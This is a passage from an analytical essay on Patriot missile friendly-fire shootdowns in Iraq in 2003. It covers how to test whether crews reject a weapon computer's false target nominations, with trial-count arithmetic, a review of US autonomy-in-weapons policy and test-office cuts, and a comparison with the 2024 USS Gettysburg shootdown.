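The two refusals that Riggs's sources described, at Alpha and Echo batteries, can't give a reliable rejection rate for combat, because reporters are much less likely to hear about a crew that quietly drops a false track than about a shootdown, which leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry. Counting the reported cases by track, crews stopped 16 false targets (one at Alpha and 15 at Echo) and failed to stop three, a rejection rate of 84%. Counting by decision, they refused twice and failed three times, a rate of 40%.

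### Whether anyone confirmed the F/A-18

Strictly speaking, a confirmation fails only when a person looks at a false target and approves it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did this. The F/A-18 shootdown is a doubtful case because, in Hawley's account, the tactical director meant only to get the launchers ready.

If that is right, the F/A-18 shootdown still counts against the rejection rate, which covers every false nomination that ends in a launch. But it is weak evidence of how well people judge targets when the weapon waits for their approval, because the officers near Karbala were still deciding, or thought they were. The third day's spurious track is a clearer example, since the crew apparently wanted to stop the launch and ran out of time.

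However, Central Command found that the operators had become increasingly confident in the missile, so they might well have approved the shot if the system had prompted them. That is reasonable to suppose, but a guess about what they would have done can't be scored as an error.

So the number of failures ranges from one to three, depending on the question. The table gives the rejection rate for each, using the same kind of invented totals as before:

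| False nominations (invented) | Only the Tornado counted | Both shootdowns | Both shootdowns and the spurious track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 99% | 98.5% |

The choice of which shootdowns to count hardly matters if there were 200 false nominations, but if there were four, it determines whether the crews caught most of the computer's errors or missed most of them. The column for the Tornado alone should also exclude any false nominations that occurred in automatic mode, but nobody knows how many there were.

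The obvious way to prevent unapproved launches is to make the weapon wait for an operator's approval. The Army's lessons-learned briefing of July 2003 recommended operating the systems manually rather than automatically, according to Government Executive.

### Tested against actual

No public source gives the rate at which Patriot crews rejected false nominations in tests before the war. Without that rate, even if someone recovered every log and found that crews in Iraq had rejected 90% of false nominations, it would be impossible to tell whether the tests had overstated their ability.

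Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in the years before the invasion. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a spokesperson for Joint Forces Command, which ran exercises involving several services. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a field evaluation in March 2000, and an exercise in April 2002 included "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces". CBS News reports that the military confirmed such problems in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, Patriot would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real.

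Like the combat record, these results include failures but not the number of false nominations the crews faced. The four F-16s could reflect four separate errors or one bad decision about a group of aircraft.

Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of testing, told CBS News that the tests used real aircraft with soldiers at the Patriot controls, and that the crews would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been live. He said the people running the programme should have known this, and he believed they did, but their priority was hitting targets. The public record contains warnings from before the war and no passing score, so it does not support the idea that crews did well in tests and then failed in combat.

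### Assumed against actual

There was also a gap between what the Army expected of operators and what they did. The Army had assumed, without testing it, that operators would make up for the computer's errors. A single shootdown is enough to refute the belief that crews would catch every error, and the Tornado counts as one even on the strictest reading of the record.

But the size of this gap is also unknown, because nobody wrote down the rate they were assuming. If planners tacitly expected perfection, the shortfall is 1 − *r*, which might be 50 percentage points or half a point. If they expected crews to be good but imperfect, the crews may have met that expectation, and the planners' mistake would have been to underestimate how many false targets the computer would produce.

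### Certified against required

The best-documented gap is between the standard the Army certified its crews to and the standard those crews needed to meet in the war. The Army's board of inquiry had called the training standard too limited for such a lethal weapon, and the information paper of September 2003 reached a similar conclusion. It listed among the problems Patriot units' focus on Table VIII, the basic crew qualification, which "limits their ability to execute assigned missions".

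The same paper describes soldiers' general knowledge of Patriot's "initialization tabular data", the values crews load before a battle, as minimal. A crew that does not know where those values come from or what they do has little basis for suspecting that Patriot has labeled a target a missile because of a badly chosen threshold. Even a fully qualified crew could lack the knowledge it needed to reject the target.

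The command in charge of Patriot during the war also had doubts about who was making the decisions. According to the Arms Control Association, the command wrote in its history of the campaign that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles, and it recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries.

All of these judgements came after the shootdowns, when training was an obvious thing to blame. The information paper is still persuasive, because staff at the air-defence school wrote it, and the school was responsible for much of the training they criticised. They were also cautious, writing that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor" in the friendly-fire incidents.

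This gap cannot be put in percentage points either, because Table VIII certified that crews could carry out procedures and did not produce a rejection rate. The evidence shows that the Army sent crews to war with a qualification that its own investigators and trainers later judged inadequate, and that it had not tested its assumption that crews would catch the computer's mistakes. There is no evidence of a measured drop in crews' ability to reject false targets between the test range and Iraq.

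## How to test a weapon that needs an operator's confirmation

A test of a weapon that needs an operator's confirmation should measure the share of wrongly nominated targets that crews reject, a figure missing from the public record on Patriot. Designing such a test is fairly easy, because the shootdowns and the later trials show which conditions evaluators left out. Running enough trials with enough different crews is harder. Even a good result would leave some doubt about what the same crews would do in a war.

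### Conditions taken from the failures of 2003

The test crews should be the people who would operate the weapon in combat. The loss of experienced operators before the PDB-7 test probably made Patriot crews in general look worse than they were, while using hand-picked experts would overstate their skill. Testers could avoid both errors by choosing crews at random from units preparing to deploy. Those crews should finish their normal training first, because testers would again learn little from unprepared ones.

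Testers should then present crews with two kinds of false nomination, without warning. In some trials, the system should label a friendly jet as a missile while the jet descends, as happened with the Tornado. In others, the screen should show a ballistic missile where there is no object. Testers should score the two kinds separately, because good results on mislabelled jets could otherwise hide poor results on false missiles.

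A test should include false nominations that are new to the crew, not just replays of the two shootdowns. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators how to query the system about a doubtful label. That is an improvement, but crews who have practised those cases may recognise them in a test. Hawley also reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events went "off-script" and operators met situations they had not trained for.

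The most realistic false tracks come from the weapon itself, but the battalion in Kuwait reportedly had no working recorders to capture them. With recordings, engineers could replay the radar data behind each false track for other crews and see which data an operator had called up before deciding. Testers should therefore check the recorders before every run.

Most of the air traffic in a test should be friendly, as it was in Iraq. No test can match the wartime ratio of friendly to hostile traffic in every run, but a test should at least not reward crews for firing without checking.

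In some trials the crew should lose contact with its headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado largely had. In others, testers should link two batteries to a battalion centre and show both batteries the same false missile, as happened near Karbala. If both batteries and the centre accept the missile as real, testers should count one failure, not three, because the decisions influenced one another.

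The time allowed should also be realistic. A test could use both of the limits given for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, 10 seconds and one minute, and report a rejection rate for each. A large difference between the two rates would suggest that earlier warning could save more aircraft than a better display. The same trials would show whether crews could keep to a set delay before firing, such as the 60 seconds proposed in 1995, while a missile seemed to be heading for them.

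*Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile-defence systems need very different software settings for field tests and for real use. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were settings of this kind. If a unit goes to war with untested settings, the test results don't measure how the weapon will perform there. Testers should therefore use the wartime settings and repeat the trials after any major change to the settings or software. Crews should take part in the repeat trials too, because better software can make operators less careful.

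### Scoring wrongful engagements and missed threats

A crew could get a perfect score on false nominations by never firing, much as Echo Battery's commanders reportedly refused all 15 tracks at once. The test therefore also needs to measure the share of real threats the crew fails to engage in time.

Testers should not merge the two scores into one percentage. Suppose a test contains 90 real missiles and 10 false targets. A crew that fires at everything makes the right decision 90% of the time. If the test contains 10 real missiles and 90 false targets, the same behavior is right only 10% of the time. The crew's separate scores are the same in both tests, because it engages all of the false targets and misses none of the real missiles.

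Scoring wrongful engagements and missed threats separately also helps to distinguish skill from caution. After an accident, a unit may become slower to fire at anything, so wrongful engagements fall and missed threats rise. If training has improved the crew's judgement, one score can improve without the other getting worse.

Commanders still have to decide how many missed threats they would accept to prevent one wrongful engagement, although a test can show them the consequences of each choice. A missile with a chemical warhead heading for a crowded camp could kill far more people than the loss of one aircraft would, while a missile heading for empty desert would kill nobody.

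Testers need a third figure, the rate at which the computer produces false nominations. They could measure it by running the radar and software for many hours among ordinary air traffic, with the launchers disconnected, and counting the errors. They cannot get this rate from the false targets they insert themselves. The count needs no decisions from a crew, so it could cover far more flights than the rest of the test.

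### How many trials it takes

Suppose that crews face 60 false nominations and reject them all. Their true failure rate may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If crews failed in 5% of trials, the chance of 60 trials in a row without a failure would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. After such a run, testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 5%. To put the limit at 1% with the same confidence, they would need about 300 trials without a failure, since 0.99^300 is 4.9%. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the limit.

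If some crews fail, the test has to be longer to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Planners have to choose a row before the test starts, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough. The shortest test also fails many good crews. A force with a true failure rate of 1%, well inside a 5% limit, would pass the 60-trial test, which allows no failures, only 55% of the time. It would pass the 124-trial test, which allows two, 87% of the time.

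By the same arithmetic, Patriot's five intercepts of five live targets in the PDB-8 test are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. A few expensive live firings can establish little on their own, though the Army supplemented these with simulation.

Testers need the full number of trials for each condition they want to judge separately. To show a failure rate below 1% for false tracks and for mislabelled aircraft, each with and without a link to headquarters, they would need about 1,200 trials without a failure. Trials with real missiles would add to that number. Only a simulator could run so many trials at a reasonable cost.

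### Why a few crews are not enough

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, and repeated decisions by one crew are not. Giving six crews 50 trials each would be the cheapest way to get 300, but it would not meet this condition.

Suppose one crew in five believes every missile label and the other four never make a mistake. The failure rate across the force is then 20%. If testers run 300 trials with six crews chosen at random, there is a 26% chance (0.8^6) that none of the six overtrusts the labels. In that case no trial would end in failure, and the formula would put the failure rate below 1%. With 300 crews and one trial each, the chance of missing the problem would be practically zero.

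If each crew always behaved the same way, testing six crews would amount to only six trials, however often each crew repeated the test. Six clean results could not rule out a failure rate as high as 39%. Real crews are less consistent, so repeated trials add some information, but testing new crews adds more. Drawing crews from different battalions also helps, because crews in the same battalion share trainers, commanders and habits.

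Repetition also changes how crews behave. The first false target may surprise a crew, but by the tenth the crew will be looking for the next one. The first trial is therefore the best guide to how the crew would behave in combat, especially if it comes late in a long, uneventful shift.

Finding 300 crews would be difficult but might be possible. The US Army has 15 Patriot battalions. If each had six batteries, as in the 1987 manual, and each battery had three crews to operate around the clock, there would be 270 crews. Rand once tested almost all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators for a single study. The Army could also add one unannounced false target to each crew's regular certification, which would produce a few hundred results per cycle without a separate test.

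### What US rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, from a semi-autonomous one, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track, identify and rank targets by itself. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits this description.

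Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not. This lighter review relies on the operator's choice of target as a safeguard, which is reasonable only if operators can reject bad targets in practice.

The evidence required about operators also differs. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes into service, the three officials must verify that its controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. For a semi-autonomous weapon, the armed service must certify that it has trained the operators, which is the kind of assurance the Patriot crews had in 2003.

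The directive's testing rules apply to both types. They require realistic operational tests and further testing after changes to the software or the operating environment. The definition of "failure" includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. This is an improvement on the Army's old practice of recording crew errors as a support problem. The directive also reflects the trade-off between the two scores. Programmes must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement. The directive does not define an acceptable level.

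The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gives more detailed instructions in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must assess the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". This is close to measuring a rejection rate, though a programme could try to satisfy the requirement with a questionnaire. The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers have never seen and that allows for spurious inputs.

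| Requirement | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators able to catch errors | Services certify their training | Testers assess whether users notice and react |
| False targets that nobody has rehearsed | Not specified | Test data withheld from developers |
| Lost communications | Listed as a cause of failure | Simulation of degraded conditions |
| Records | Data collection after the initial operational test | Testers document unexpected outcomes |
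| Retesting | After relevant changes | Through the weapon's service life |
| Number of trials and pass mark | None | None |

The manual lets testers define how much testing is adequate, so a programme could comply by showing a few false targets to two or three crews. That would provide some information about the display but very little about the failure rate.

It is also uncertain how far the manual would apply to an older weapon. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a computer that recommends targets from fixed rules, as Patriot's did, but most of its procedures concern models that learn from data. For those models, it requires measures such as accuracy and precision. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, which on a missile-warning display would be the share of missile symbols that stand for real missiles. But CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation,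 has cautioned that technical measures of a system may not match how it performs in operation. A precise classifier could still lead its crew to trust it too much.

On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the latest publicly known version is still the one from 2023. In a letter a week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or restricted operators' judgement. Gallego also warned in the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire.

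A defence official responded to such concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is looser, since it allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A person in the loop may also be bad at catching errors. According to Hawley, air-defence systems such as Patriot had worked for some 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice, officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

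### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Much of the public evidence that Patriot training remained inadequate after 2003 comes from DOT&E's annual reports. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. He said in his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year by removing redundant work that the law did not require.

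*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the effects, shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. In the area responsible for land warfare, they fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the total cut higher, at nearly 100 civilian posts. The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees dropped from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors.

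GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". A test of crews' judgement is easily dropped in these circumstances. It needs more crews, simulator time and analysis than a missile firing, and it will most likely reveal problems with training, which the programme manager does not control. Hegseth's order leaves fewer independent staff to notice when a test plan contains no false targets, though it does not cancel any test of crews' judgement, and the armed services still run their own trials.

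Even at full size, the DOT&E office did not always get problems fixed. Shortfalls in Patriot training persisted through years of its critical reports. Late testing is another weakness. In December 2025 GAO recommended that Pentagon test policy require repeated testing and continuous input from users during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For a weapon that needs an operator's confirmation, developers could show false targets to soldiers on an early prototype of the display, while the display is still cheap to change.

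### How far the Patriot case applies to other weapons

Patriot is an imperfect model for a weapon that needs an operator's confirmation, because the launchers near Karbala fired in automatic mode. The Tornado is therefore the only clear case of a crew approving a wrong target, and one case is not enough to estimate how often crews with other weapons would do the same.

The time available also differs. Patriot crews had seconds, or a minute at best, and believed that hesitation could kill them. The operator of a drone watching a parked vehicle may have half an hour and face no personal danger. The 2003 evidence is most relevant to weapons that defend against fast attacks, and much less so where an operator can wait for a second source of information.

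The Patriot's age is a more complicated objection. Its computers were slow and classified objects with fixed rules. A modern system trained on large amounts of radar data may make far fewer mistakes, which would prevent many wrongful launches even if crews were no better at catching the mistakes that remained. But those mistakes may be harder for crews to anticipate. Engineers could have told a Patriot crew that a jet descending at a certain speed and angle might look like an anti-radiation missile. The 2024 test manual describes AI models as often complex and dependent on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. If developers do not know when a model is likely to be wrong, operators cannot easily learn when to doubt it.

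Newer technology strengthens the case for testing the crew and computer together. The sample-size calculation does not depend on the technology.

No trial fully reproduces combat, and crews may be more or less careful in a test than they would be in a war. They know evaluators are watching and nobody will die, so they may check each target more carefully. But real danger can also make people more careful, as it seems to have done at Alpha Battery. Testers also have to present false targets far more often than they would occur in most wars, because collecting 300 of them would otherwise take years. This makes crews more suspicious and probably raises their scores.

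Because of these limits, a bad test result is stronger evidence that a weapon and its crews are not ready than a good result is that they are safe. A crew that accepts many false missiles in a quiet simulator, with nothing at stake, is unlikely to do better when frightened and tired, but even a crew that rejects them all might accept a false missile under attack.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

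A later US Navy shootdown is a useful comparison with the 2003 Patriot shootdowns because a person clearly decided to fire. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and destroyed one. Nobody died. The Navy published its investigation a year later.

As in Iraq, the crew had good reason to expect a missile. The carrier's strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier. Hours before the shootdown, it carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking shipping, and then defended itself against missiles and drones. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy's count of two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones shot down, with reports of more in the air.

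They also lacked reliable information. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports that the cruiser's data link to other ships and aircraft dropped in and out, and that problems with IFF and radar made identification harder. Some people elsewhere in the strike group could see that something was wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown an enemy missile, but this did not prevent the shootdown.

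The jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the team in the ship's combat information centre believed they were cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). If that is right, the crew supplied the wrong label, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns the computer did. A test that included only the computer's mistakes would not have revealed this weakness, so testers should also include friendly aircraft that the system cannot identify.

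The Navy's investigators criticized the cruiser's captain much more harshly than Central Command had criticized the Patriot crews. Task & Purpose reports that they found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. In a statement quoted by Janes, it also blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the strike group, and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.

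A cruiser's captain has far more experience than a Patriot lieutenant and a much larger team. The cruiser's shootdown therefore weakens the idea that the Army could have solved its problem just by putting senior people in a bigger command post. It also suggests that testers should examine whether a junior operator who doubts a target can stop a commander who does not. Equipment also mattered, since the Navy spent $55 million correcting faults in the ship's Aegis combat system after the incident.

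The Gettysburg case shows that people can still approve the wrong target with newer equipment than Patriot had in 2003. One engagement destroyed a friendly jet and another nearly did. The published findings do not give the number of friendly aircraft that Navy crews doubted and correctly left alone, so we cannot use them to calculate the missing rejection rate or how often crews approve the wrong target.

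*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. It does not name the weapon or give a cause. Until investigators establish both, nobody can tell whether an operator approved a computer's false target, made the mistake without the computer, or never had a decision to make. The losses are evidence that friendly fire from the ground is still a danger, but not that any particular type of control failed.

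### Limiting where and when the weapon may fire

Test scores may never be good enough to justify using such a weapon everywhere. If a force faces 200 false nominations per campaign, its crews must reject 99.95% of them to average one wrongful launch in ten campaigns. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trials without an error, ideally each with a different crew, and no army has that many Patriot crews.

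The alternative is to reduce the number of false nominations that can lead to a launch, which commanders could do by restricting the types of target the weapon may fire at, or where and when it may fire. With the same tolerance of one wrongful launch in ten campaigns, 60 clean trials would justify using the weapon where commanders expected no more than two false nominations per campaign, and 300 clean trials would justify using it where they expected no more than ten.

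If Postol was right that Iraq had no anti-radiation missiles, commanders might have saved the Tornado by barring launches at supposed anti-radiation missiles unless there was evidence that Iraq had some. This limit on targets would not have required the crew to recognise the jet, so it would have worked equally well with a tired, inexperienced or overtrusting crew.

Hawley argues more broadly for what he calls "prudent use", in which trust always depends on the situation and crews learn from experience where the system needs closer checking. He doubts that training alone can solve the problem, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, most people cannot sustain the high rejection rate that an army may be relying on.

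Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already contains part of this idea. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else to stop or seek further input from an operator. But this limit would not have been enough in 2003, because both aircraft were inside the area the batteries were defending.

Limits on firing can also let real attacks through. The Air Force's approval rule after the F/A-18 shootdown left almost no time to stop a ballistic missile. Intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong, and an enemy who learns of a protected corridor may attack through it. Requiring independent early warning before a launch would have exposed many false tracks in Iraq, but it could also have blocked shots at real missiles, because warnings did not always get through.

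People can also misunderstand a limit, as apparently happened with the standby procedure near Karbala. Limits are more dependable when the software enforces them and clearly shows the crew whether they are on. Engineers can then test them in thousands of simulated runs without needing a new crew for each.

An army could combine the two approaches by starting with narrow limits and widening them as clean trials with new crews accumulate. If a software update changes how the computer labels targets, the earlier trials become weak evidence, and the army should return to the narrower limits until it has retested its crews.
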